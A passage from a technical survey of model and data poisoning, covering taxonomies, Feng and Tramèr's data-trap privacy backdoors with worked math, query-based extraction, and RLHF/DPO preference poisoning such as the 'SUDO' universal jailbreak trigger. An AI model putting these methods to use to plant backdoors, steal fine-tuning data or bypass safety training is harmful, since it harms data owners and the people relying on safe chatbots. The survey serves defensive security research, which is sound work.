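|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, machine learning list | Model poisoning | Supply chain; also data poisoning | Supply chain | Data poisoning, or "model skewing" | Probably model poisoning |
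| OWASP, language model list, 2025 | Data and model poisoning, by title | Data and model poisoning, or supply chain | Data and model poisoning | Data and model poisoning | No clear place |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Development-environment model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning; also data poisoning | Development-environment or supply-chain model poisoning | Data poisoning | Data or model poisoning |
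| NIST | Model poisoning | Model poisoning | Model poisoning, if in scope | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
| MITRE | Poison AI Model | Poison AI Model | Embed Malware | Training data poisoning | Probably Poison AI Model |
| RAND | Model manipulation | Model manipulation | Model manipulation | Outside the definition | No clear place |

The edited checkpoint is the easiest case to classify, since every scheme puts it under model poisoning or an equivalent. Most schemes treat the false preference label as a data attack, though it could also fit "model skewing" in OWASP's machine learning list, which covers attackers who feed false feedback into a system that learns from it. The AI Exchange defines model poisoning broadly enough to include the annotator, so someone who reads only the heading could mistakenly think the annotator controls the weights.

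The schemes treat malware differently because "the model" can mean either the weights or the whole file. NIST refers to suppliers who poison models "with malicious code", but leaves attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to other taxonomies. A malware scanner can search the bank's model file for dangerous instructions but will not find a backdoor in the weights, so a clean scan should give the bank no confidence that its reader handles dotted 1s correctly.

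The schemes differ most in how they classify a shared checkpoint. Suppose a supplier could produce exactly the same weights either by editing a model by hand or by training it on dotted 1s. The bank would download identical files and have the same options, but a strict reading of OWASP's definitions would class the edit as model poisoning and the training as data poisoning. That difference matters to an honest supplier trying to work out whether an intruder got into its dataset or its model store. NIST's classification is more useful to the bank because it treats a maliciously designed model as model poisoning however the attacker produced the weights.

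## Feng and Tramèr: tampering with a model before it is fine-tuned

Most of the attacks described so far make a model misbehave, but Feng and Tramèr's attacker uses write access to steal data. The attacker tampers with a pretrained model so that fine-tuning copies some of the victim's training examples into the weights, where the attacker can later find them. If the bank fine-tuned a tampered handwriting model on its own cheques, the supplier might recover legible images of some of them.

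Feng and Tramèr call this a privacy backdoor, using "backdoor" slightly more broadly than usual. Nobody has to give the finished model a trigger, because the victim's own examples activate the hidden mechanism during fine-tuning.

### One change, made before fine-tuning

The attacker changes the pretrained weights once and then hands the model over. The victim's task has its own set of classes, so the victim adds a new output layer with random starting weights. It then fine-tunes the whole model over several passes through its data, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on a small batch of examples at each step. The attacker sees none of this and controls neither the data nor the training settings. Afterwards, the attacker can either read the fine-tuned weights (white-box access) or only query the model.

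Feng and Tramèr describe their attacker as weaker than the ones in earlier work on federated learning, which seems fair. Their attacker writes weights once and reads at most once, possibly thousands of training steps later, whereas a malicious server in federated learning can write new weights and read fresh updates in every round.

The paper therefore only partly supports assuming an attacker with "full white-box control" of a model. The attacker can set all the initial weights except those in the new output layer, and may be able to read the final weights. But the attacker never edits the deployed model, and relies on the victim's fine-tuning to capture the training data. Justifying an attacker who can edit a model after fine-tuning requires a different citation.

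### How a data trap works

The mechanism is a single unit near the start of the network, which Feng and Tramèr call a data trap. It computes

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b),$$

where $x$ is the input, $w$ and $b$ are weights chosen by the attacker ($b$ is known as the bias), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit fires when $w\cdot x+b$ is positive. The attacker sets $b$ low enough that very few inputs make it fire.

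While the unit is silent, small changes to $w$ and $b$ make no difference to the model's answer, so SGD leaves them alone. Suppose it then fires on an input $\hat x$, and let $g=\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h$ be the rate at which the loss rises as $h$ rises. The gradients are

$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=g\,\hat x,\qquad \nabla_b\mathcal{L}=g.$$

In the sum, each weight is multiplied by one coordinate of the input, and the bias is added alone. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore cancels $g$ and leaves $\hat x$, the training example.

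Fowl and colleagues had already used this division against federated learning in 2021, where the server sees the updates directly. Feng and Tramèr's attacker has to work from the final weights. With learning rate $\eta$, one SGD step turns the trap's weights into

$$w'=w-\eta g\,\hat x,\qquad b'=b-\eta g,$$

so $(w'-w)/(b'-b)=\hat x$. The attacker chose $w$ and $b$ and can read $w'$ and $b'$, and does not need to know $\eta$ or $g$. But this only works if the trap fires in a single step. If it fires again on another cheque, the division returns a blend of the two.

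The trap therefore has to shut itself after its first catch. For a new input $x$, the updated unit computes

$$w'\cdot x+b'=(w\cdot x+b)-\eta g\,(\hat x\cdot x+1)$$

before the ReLU. If every coordinate of every input lies between 0 and 1, the last bracket is at least 1. A large enough positive $g$ then makes the whole expression negative for any input, so the unit never fires again and its weights stay as they are until training ends. Feng and Tramèr compare the trap to a latch, the circuit that holds a bit in a computer's memory.

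An image with only two pixels is enough to see this. Let $w=(1,1)$ and $b=-1.5$, so that the trap fires only when the two brightness values add up to more than 1.5. The input $(0.9,0.8)$ gives 0.2 and the trap fires. If the gradient $g$ is 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new values are

$$w'=(1,1)-0.5\,(0.9,0.8)=(0.55,0.60),\qquad b'=-1.5-0.5=-2.0.$$

The brightest possible image, $(1,1)$, now gives $0.55+0.60-2.0=-0.85$, so no image in the unit square can reopen the trap. The change in $w$ is $(-0.45,-0.40)$ and the change in $b$ is $-0.5$. Dividing the first by the second gives $(0.9,0.8)$, the stolen image.

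A gradient of 1 would have been too small. The weights would have become $(0.91,0.92)$ with a bias of $-1.6$, and a very bright image could still have set off the trap.

A negative gradient is worse for the attacker. With $g=-5$, the weights grow to $(1.45,1.40)$ and the bias rises to $-1.0$. The same image now gives 1.425 instead of 0.2. The trap fired on an eighth of the unit square before the update and now fires on about three quarters of it. Later examples will keep changing its weights, so the attacker will probably recover nothing useful.

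### Making the gradient positive

The attacker can make $g$ large by connecting the trap to the rest of the network through a very large weight, $a$. The sign is harder to control, because it depends on the output layer, which the victim initialises at random. Write $v_i$ for the weight that carries the trap's signal to class $i$, $s_i$ for the probability that the model gives to that class, and $y$ for the correct class. Then

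$$g=a\left(\sum_i s_i v_i-v_y\right).$$

The sum is an average of the $v_i$, weighted by the model's probabilities. When the trap fires, its signal dominates all others, and the model puts nearly all its probability on the class $j$ with the largest $v_j$. The bracket is then close to $v_j-v_y$, which is positive whenever $j$ is a wrong answer. Training corrects this confident mistake by turning the trap off.

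If $j$ is the right answer, no average of the $v_i$ can exceed $v_y$, so the gradient is not positive and the trap does not shut. With $C$ classes and random output weights, this happens with probability about $1/C$, so the trap succeeds with probability about $1-1/C$. That is 90% for the ten digits on a cheque and 99.9% for ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes. The paper gives $1-1/C$ as the probability of failure in one sentence, but this is clearly a slip, because the next sentence gives $k(1-1/C)$ as the expected number of inputs captured by $k$ traps.

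By the formula, half of an attacker's traps would fail in a spam filter, which has only two classes. But some suppliers publish a complete classifier, such as one for medical images, which the victim then adapts. In that case the attacker also sets the output layer and can connect each trap to a class that is likely to be wrong. When Feng and Tramèr did this in a small network, none of the traps became unrecoverable.

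The attacker also has to choose how easily a trap fires. Let $p$ be the share of training inputs that fire it, $D$ the size of the dataset and $B$ the size of a batch. At least one input in the dataset has to fire the trap, so $p$ should be above $1/D$. Two such inputs should rarely share a batch, because the trap would then store a mixture of them, so $p$ should be far below $1/B$. In the small-network experiment, $D$ was 10,000 and $B$ was 64, so the limits were 0.01% and 1.6%. Feng and Tramèr chose 0.1%. Ten images could then fire each trap, and when one did, there was a roughly 6% chance that another was in the same batch.

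This range is wide enough that an attacker could rely on a rough guess about the victim's data, perhaps based on a similar public dataset. Feng and Tramèr only simulated the guess, by calculating each threshold from the victim's actual data and setting it loosely to allow for the attacker's ignorance. The attack would probably still work with a moderately wrong guess, but their experiments do not show how wrong the guess could be before the attack failed.

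An attacker can also aim a trap at a certain kind of example by using a "bait" image as the trap's weights. The images caught this way tended to resemble the bait, often in their backgrounds.

### Fitting traps into a transformer

Feng and Tramèr also built traps into two widely used transformers, the Vision Transformer (ViT) for images and BERT for text. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are small square patches of an image or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of blocks. A simple trap would capture one word from each of many sentences, so to recover whole sentences they used groups of traps that activate together. Each trap in a group responds to one position in the sequence, and all of them respond to the same label, computed by averaging the input's tokens.

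The traps are near the input and the gradient that shuts them comes from the output layer, so the attacker must also pass the traps' signals through every block in between. This is difficult because layer normalisation rescales the signals and the GELU function, a smoothed version of ReLU, never shuts off completely. Feng and Tramèr worked around both problems by adding large constants and suppressing weak signals.

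The tampering takes up room that the model would otherwise use for its job. Their ViT had 8 of its 12 blocks left for ordinary processing, and 448 of the 768 numbers that describe each token. Their BERT had 512 of the 768 numbers left. In effect, the victim downloads a smaller transformer than the one advertised.

### What the attacker recovered

The small network had three layers and 64 traps, and was trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. After 20 passes through the data, most reconstructions were indistinguishable from the originals. The others were mixtures of two images, or noise from traps that had failed to shut.

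Feng and Tramèr used the ViT to recover recognisable pictures from Caltech 101, a dataset of photographs in 101 classes. The recovered pictures were greyscale and low-resolution because each trap had room for only an 8 by 8 version of a 32 by 32 patch. They also recovered sentences word for word from BERT, which they had fine-tuned to sort questions into the 50 classes of the TREC-50 dataset. One was "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" Another reconstruction was a question about why heavy objects travel downhill faster, followed by "go to college?", because traps left over from a short question had caught the end of another.

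Loss of accuracy is a bigger problem for the attacker than compute, since the tampering and the reconstruction both take seconds on a laptop. After fine-tuning on Caltech 101, an untouched ViT reached 95.0% accuracy, the cut-down version without traps reached 91.3%, and the version with traps reached 82.6%. A user who expected the usual performance of a well-known model would have good reason to be suspicious. Feng and Tramèr suggest hiding the traps in a larger model to make up the difference, which is plausible, but they did not try it. Their tampered BERT reached 78% on TREC-50, and they give no figure for a clean BERT on the same task.

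Feng and Tramèr also recovered few training examples. For the main BERT experiment, they list 16 reconstructions from 5,452 training questions, and several of those mix more than one question. The number of classes limits how many traps a transformer can safely hold. A trap that fails to shut keeps sending large gradients through the model and can ruin it, so they mostly used fewer traps than classes, which keeps the expected number of failures below one. They also report only the runs in which the model remained usable, arguing that a victim whose fine-tuning failed would change the settings and try again. That is reasonable, but a few failed runs might also lead the victim to choose another model.

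Losing 16 short questions would not matter much to most organisations, but a leak of 16 medical records would be a serious breach, and the victim would have no obvious sign of it.

### With queries alone

Feng and Tramèr showed on a small CIFAR-10 network that an attacker who cannot read the fine-tuned weights can sometimes work them out from the model's outputs. The attacker sends inputs of the form $(c,0,\dots,0)$ and varies $c$. Because the trap connects to a large weight, the slope of the model's output changes sharply at $c=-b'/w'_1$, where the trap starts to fire. Repeating this for each coordinate gives all the trap's weights up to a common factor. A large update to the trap leaves the stolen image clearly visible in these weights. The attack needed fewer than 10,000 queries for an image with 3,072 values.

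The method also works only if the service lets the attacker submit arbitrary numbers, including ones that no camera would produce, and returns fairly precise scores. Feng and Tramèr did not extend it to transformers.

Membership inference is easier. The attacker already has a record, such as one customer's cheque, and wants to know whether the victim trained on it. Feng and Tramèr set the weights so that one unit responds strongly only to that record. Fine-tuning changes that unit's weights only if the record is in the training data, so the attacker queries the model with the record before and after fine-tuning and checks whether the scores changed. The test is always right, but the attacker must choose the record before releasing the model.

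### Differential privacy

The membership test also matters for victims who train with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a training run can reveal about any one example. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by a single cheque. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

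Here $\delta$ is a very small allowance. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, adding the cheque can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, the limit is about 3,000 times, which is a weak guarantee.

The standard method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise before each step. Its proof covers an unlikely worst case, in which one weight gets a large gradient if and only if a particular example is present, and the attacker sees every noisy step. Many people assumed that real models leak much less than in this worst case, so they accepted values of $\varepsilon$ above 8 to get better accuracy.

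A malicious supplier can bring about half of the worst case, because the membership trap concentrates the target's gradient on a few chosen weights at every step in which the target appears. Feng and Tramèr calculated how much an attacker would learn from the final model alone. For proven values of $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 8, the leakage corresponded to an $\varepsilon$ that was 64% to 73% of the proven value. When the proven value was 8, the leakage corresponded to about 5.8, or a factor of roughly 300, which is well short of 3,000 but far more than the optimists had assumed.

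The leakage stays below the proven limit, so the result does not break differential privacy. However, a victim who does not trust the supplier should expect leakage as high as the limit allows and choose a small $\varepsilon$. The experiments were fairly favourable to the attacker. The victim froze most of a small image network and trained only the last layer or layers, and the figures assume that the target's whole gradient falls on the trap (in practice, at least 97% of it did).

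### Attackers who only query

Two other groups were working on privacy backdoors at the same time. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, and Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PreCurious*, assume that the attacker can only query the fine-tuned model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) later took the same approach with chatbots in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. In all three papers, the attacker has write access to the initial weights and changes them mainly through ordinary training, though Liu and colleagues also edit some weights directly.

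| | Before the victim's training | After it | What the attacker needs to know | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | Edits the weights by hand | Reads the weights, or queries a small model | Roughly how the victim's data is distributed | A few complete training examples |
| Wen and colleagues | Trains the model on chosen records | Queries it and sees its scores | The records to test | Whether each record was in the training data |
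| Liu and colleagues | Trains the model on similar data, may also edit some weights, and recommends settings | Queries it and sees its loss | Data of the same kind | Which records were in the training data, and some of their text |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trains the model to obey a secret instruction | Queries it and sees only text | Common opening words of questions | Questions from the training data |

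Wen and colleagues choose target records in advance and train the pretrained model to give them an abnormal loss. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{other}-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{target},$$

which preserves performance on other data while making the model very bad at the targets. If the victim trains on a target, its loss falls sharply, and if not, it stays high. This worked poorly for language models, so there they changed the minus sign to a plus and made the model memorise every target. Fine-tuning reinforces the memory of the targets in the victim's data, while the rest fade.

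Feng and Tramèr measured the share of true members that the attacker could identify while wrongly identifying 1% of non-members as members. For CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, poisoning raised this share from 19% to 50%, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. For GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, the share rose from 5% to 87% on a set of personal details. The second result somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because the victim's data contained each of those details ten times. Surprisingly, the share was 66% for records of the same kind that the attacker had not targeted. The attacker still needs a copy of a record to test whether it was in the fine-tuning data, but apparently does not need it when poisoning the model.

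Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has data similar to the victim's but none of the victim's records. The attacker publishes a language model with a tutorial that recommends a fine-tuning method and a rule for when to stop. If the victim will stop after a fixed number of passes over the data, the attacker first trains the model on similar data, so that fine-tuning spends less time on general patterns and more on memorising individual records. If the victim will stop at a certain level of performance, the attacker instead weakens the model a little by scaling down some of its weights, so that the victim trains it for longer and it trains on each record more times.

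The gains depend heavily on a good reference model. The attacker compares the fine-tuned model's loss on a record with that of another model trained on similar data, to allow for text that is easy to predict anyway. With this comparison and adapters (small trainable modules added to a frozen model), the attack raised the area under the curve on a set of emails from 81% to 93%. The area under the curve is the chance that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does, so guessing gives 50%. Without the reference model, in a milder version of the attack, it rose only from 55.0% to 55.6%.

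Their most striking claim is that the attack exposed three email addresses even though the victim trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. At that level, adding one record can make any result only about 5% more likely, apart from $\delta$, so fine-tuning on one record can hardly have revealed an address. But the attacker in this experiment also had a copy of the victim's dataset with the addresses masked, and the guarantee covers single records, not an address that appears in many of them. The extra information or the repetition probably explains the result, which makes it a weak argument against differential privacy, though still a good reason to be careful about releasing "anonymised" data.

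Zhang and colleagues recover far more of the victim's data. Before releasing a language model, the attacker uses their own dataset to train it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating, word for word, a user question from its training data that starts with a given word. After the victim fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the victim's questions instead. This is a backdoor in the ordinary sense, with the instruction as its trigger.

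They tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on fine-tuning sets of 5,000 examples. At best, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the questions exactly, or 94.9% when the opening words were known in advance. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the victim would have no reason to suspect the model. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the instruction recovered 39.6% of the questions with the backdoor and 9.1% without it. Zhang and colleagues point out that Feng and Tramèr's query attack would not work in this setting, because a chatbot's users cannot feed it arbitrary vectors.

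However, the attacker samples 2,000 outputs for each opening word, so covering the 50 most common words could take 100,000 queries. Some of the outputs are invented questions, which the attacker must separate from the real ones. The attack also depends on the victim training the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which was the default in several popular fine-tuning tools. Training on the answers alone would remove what Zhang and colleagues regard as the basis of the attack.

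Other precautions failed or had drawbacks. Asking the model in plain words to reveal its training questions exposed a backdoor that used a natural instruction, but not one whose instruction began with the nonsense words "abc ijk xyz". Fine-tuning for longer could make the theft easier, because the model memorised more. Differential privacy reduced the leakage but substantially lowered performance.

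### LoRA and Adam

Feng and Tramèr assumed full fine-tuning with SGD and left other methods to future work. However, developers now commonly adapt large language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and the Adam optimiser or its variant AdamW. Both LoRA and these optimisers interfere with data traps.

LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

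$$W_{new}=W+BA.$$

A trap in $W$ can't store anything because its weights never change. The added term can carry only limited information because its rank is at most the width of the thin matrices, often 16 or so. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the term can change the layer, and hundreds of traps holding different examples would need hundreds of directions.

LoRA also seems to reduce leakage from models that nobody has tampered with. *SOFT* (2025), a paper on protecting fine-tuning data by obscuring selected parts of it, found that a 6.9-billion-parameter language model leaked less after LoRA than after full fine-tuning to the same performance. But *LoRA-Leak* (2025) showed that membership inference is still a threat after LoRA, especially when the attacker compares the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. A supplier always has the pretrained model, and so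 does everybody else if it is public. *LoRA-Leak* also found that leaving certain parts of the model out of fine-tuning reduced the risk.

Starting from a poisoned model removes much of LoRA's advantage. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker identified 2% of members after LoRA on a clean model and 33% after LoRA on a poisoned one, compared with 87% after full fine-tuning on a poisoned model, all at a 1% false positive rate. QLoRA, a version that stores the frozen weights in fewer bits, reduced the 33% to 5% with 4-bit weights, but the resulting model was slightly worse. Liu and colleagues also found that poisoned models leaked more than clean ones under LoRA on all three datasets they tested. These attacks can work under LoRA because they do not have to store an exact copy of anything in a particular weight.

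Adam causes a different problem. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is why the division returns the input. Adam rescales each weight's movement by the recent size of its gradients, so on the first update every weight moves by about $\eta$, up or down, however large its gradient. In the two-pixel example, both weights and the bias would change by the same amount. The division would return $(1,1)$ for any combination of bright and half-bright pixels, and the attacker could not tell which were which.

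*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the trap to these conditions, although for federated learning. A malicious server sends its clients an adapter with 2,000 memorising units. Each unit fires only when a certain sum falls within its own narrow band, so nearly every training example gets a unit to itself. The units add the same amount to every feature, and the layer normalisation that follows subtracts it, so the model's performance does not suffer.

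Adam still removes everything except the signs, but word embeddings have positive and negative coordinates, and the pattern of signs is often enough to identify the word or one close to it. For example, "Beyoncé announced a hiatus" was reconstructed as "Beyoncy announced several hiatus". The attack reconstructed 59% to 79% of the examples according to the paper's summary, though one of the detailed results is 53%. The attack works when the rest of the model uses LoRA, but the memorising layer has to be a full adapter because a low-rank update would blur what it stores.

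The server in this attack has powers that Feng and Tramèr's supplier lacks. It chooses the adapter's design, including a non-standard activation function that a careful client might notice in the code, and it receives an update after only 16 training steps. Each step uses 50 examples, so the client goes through its 800-example dataset exactly once. On a second pass, the same example would probably activate the same unit again, and the update would no longer record that example cleanly. Feng and Tramèr's traps can withstand a dozen passes because they shut after their first capture, but they depend on SGD to shut.

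## RLHF label manipulation: an attacker who never touches the weights

The suppliers who planted privacy backdoors all had write access to a model before the victim trained it. An attacker working as an RLHF annotator has no such access. They compare a chatbot's answers and mark the better one, and they rely on the developer's training to turn their false labels into a backdoor.

### How preferences reach the weights

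Suppose the bank is building a chatbot for its customers. The bank first fine-tunes a pretrained model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and an annotator picks the better one in each pair, for instance the less harmful one.

The bank uses these choices to train the reward model, which gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs:

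$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right).$$

If the reward model scores the annotator's chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 82%, and the loss is 0.20. If an attacker swaps the label, the loss on the same pair is 1.70, and training lowers the score of the response the annotator chose and raises the score of the other.

The bank then trains the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The chatbot $\pi$ writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

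$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\right).$$

The second term penalizes drift from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{ref}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Nobody labels anything at this stage because the reward model replaces the annotators.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For any given reward, the chatbot that maximises the objective above has a known form, in which $\pi(y|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{ref})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Substituting it into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the chatbot:

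$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Under DPO a false label acts on the chatbot's weights directly, while under PPO it has to work through the reward model first.

### An annotator with a secret word

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is the best-known study of this attacker. The attacker is an annotator who wants a chatbot to refuse harmful requests from everyone except people who know a secret word, such as "SUDO" (the name of a Unix command that gives a user administrator's rights). The backdoor is universal because the word should make the chatbot comply with any harmful request, even on topics that never came up in training.

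The annotator writes prompts, receives two answers from the model, and labels one as better. To carry out the attack, the annotator puts the secret word in some harmful prompts and labels the more harmful answer to each as better. The annotator cannot write the answers, change other people's data or alter the training, and labels nothing during the PPO stage.

Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage, so the trigger appears there too, and that the developer does not check for false labels. Both assumptions were true of the Anthropic procedure on which they modelled their setup, where the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers. They note that giving these two jobs to different people could make the process more robust.

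If different annotators wrote the prompts and labelled the responses, each dishonest annotator would have much less power. Someone who can only flip labels can't add "SUDO" to a prompt. Like the bribed labeller of cheques, this attacker has to use a trigger that already occurs in the data, or try to change the chatbot's behaviour in general without one. "Label manipulation" is therefore a slightly misleading name for Rando and Tramèr's attack, which depends on the prompts as much as on the labels.

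Other papers on poisoned preferences give the attacker more power than an annotator has. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker adds complete comparisons, including the answers, which is closer to what a hostile data supplier could do. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), a platform that runs RLHF for its customers flips the labels on a chosen topic. Such a platform has the same power over the weights as the outsourced trainer in BadNets. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) also describes attackers who corrupt the reward in RLHF, but these attackers publish the model themselves, as in *Backdoor Collapse*, so they have write access. Rachapudi and colleagues point out that editing the weights would save them the cost of training.

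### What the poisoned comparisons did in 2023

Hiring annotators was too expensive, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on Anthropic's public dataset of about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons. They added the trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels on those comparisons. Then they trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter reward models based on LLaMA-2 and measured how often each gave the higher score to the answer the original annotator had preferred.

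| Share poisoned | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning about 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, was enough to push accuracy on triggered prompts below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scores 74% on ordinary prompts would score 26% on triggered prompts if the trigger reversed all its judgements, so the reversal was almost complete when 10% of comparisons were poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall.

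Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor appeared when 5% of the comparisons (more than 2,100) were poisoned, and became stronger at 10%. Model size made no clear difference, since 5% was enough for both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chatbots. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. Whether it is depends on how the developer divides the labeling. If twenty annotators share it equally, each supplies 5% of the comparisons, so a single dishonest annotator would have to poison every comparison they label to reach that share.

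The attack needed less poisoned data in two variations. Poisoning 3% was enough when the developer ran PPO for two passes through the data, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. The attack also worked when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other harmful topics.

By their measure, the poisoned chatbots stayed harmless on ordinary prompts. However, in several of the sample conversations, the chatbots trained on 10% poison answered an ordinary harmful prompt with only three dots. That reply is harmless, but a tester who read the conversations would probably have suspected a problem. Even the unpoisoned chatbots often replied "Sorry, what?", so the pipeline fell short of a commercial one.

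### Why the second stage gets in the way

During PPO, the chatbot writes the answers and the reward model labels them, so the attacker can choose neither. A corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only after the chatbot writes one, which it may seldom do at first. More poison helps the attacker because it puts the trigger in more prompts, giving the chatbot more chances to write a harmful answer and receive a high score for it.

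More poison also makes the reward model's mistakes larger. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, but PPO responds to the size of the gap. By the formula for the best chatbot, a gap of $m$ in favour of the harmful answer multiplies its odds by $e^{m/\beta}$. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the starting model gives the harmful one 1% of the time. That share rises to 2.7% if $m/\beta$ is 1, and to 80% if it is 6. A reward model can therefore be wrong about most triggered prompts and hardly change the chatbot, if it is wrong by a small margin. Rando and Tramèr found that the margins grew with the share of poison, which fits this explanation, though they did not test it separately. Another reason they suggest is that human annotators disagree so often that RLHF has to tolerate many wrong labels anyway.

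The second stage, reinforcement learning, also helps the attacker, who needs it to make the backdoor universal. When Rando and Tramèr used only supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, the trigger did not unlock topics outside the training set, even at a 10% poisoning rate.

### DPO and the two 0.5% figures

If the second stage protects the chatbot, DPO should be much easier to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, using the same dataset and again adding a trigger and swapping labels. When they picked the comparisons to poison at random, they had to poison 4% to 5% of the data for DPO, about the same as for PPO.

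In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO on 10% poisoned pairs had only limited success, although both models had clearly learned the false preferences. The share of poisoned pairs for which they gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative rose from 6.5% to 98.7% in one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% in the other. A possible explanation is that the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely. For example, if a harmful answer starts with a probability of 1% and a polite refusal with 10%, training could reduce the loss by lowering these to 0.5% and 0.1%. The model would then favour the harmful answer over that particular refusal by five to one, but would give it half as often as before.

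Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons can work about as well as poisoning 4% at random, if the attacker chooses them well. They trained a clean model on the whole dataset, used it to find the comparisons whose reversal would most strongly contradict its training, and poisoned those. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model trained for five passes through the data at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. After two passes, the rating with 0.5% selected poison was 2.09, hardly more than the 1.99 for 0.5% random poison. With Mistral 7B, the effect of selected poison was weak at 0.5% and strong at 1%.

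This attacker needs more access than an ordinary annotator has. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the selection as "white box", which here means read access to a model trained on the clean data. The attacker also needs the complete dataset in advance and the power to alter any comparison in it. A stand-in model might not help much, since the most useful comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma. The overlap between Mistral and Gemma was 22%.

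This 0.5% is easy to confuse with Rando and Tramèr's, which is the share of randomly chosen poison that corrupts a reward model, without necessarily affecting the chatbot. Pathmanathan and colleagues' figure is for a finished chatbot, but with carefully selected poison. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on auditing preference data, cites their figure without mentioning the selection, so someone who read only *SAFER* could easily overestimate what an annotator can do.

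### Flipping labels and nothing else

The attack is far harder without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that an attacker who only flipped labels and wanted a generally harmful chatbot had to flip about 25% of them, even with careful selection. That had roughly the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which makes the labels uninformative. They consider 25% impractical, which seems right.

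An attacker with a narrower goal can flip fewer labels. *SAFER* reports that Wu and colleagues manipulated models in 2024 by flipping 0.3% of the labels, again choosing which ones to flip. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies the minimum cost of steering a reward model to a chosen target by flipping labels.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the theory for DPO in a simplified setting. Their chatbot is log-linear, meaning that it scores an answer by a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)$ of fixed features. Let $v$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other one, and let $z$ measure how strongly the model already agrees with the label. The gradient of the DPO loss on this pair is

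$$-\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v,$$

and after a flip it is $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. The difference is $\beta v$, which does not depend on $\theta$. So a flipped label gives the training a constant push in a fixed direction, however far the training has got.

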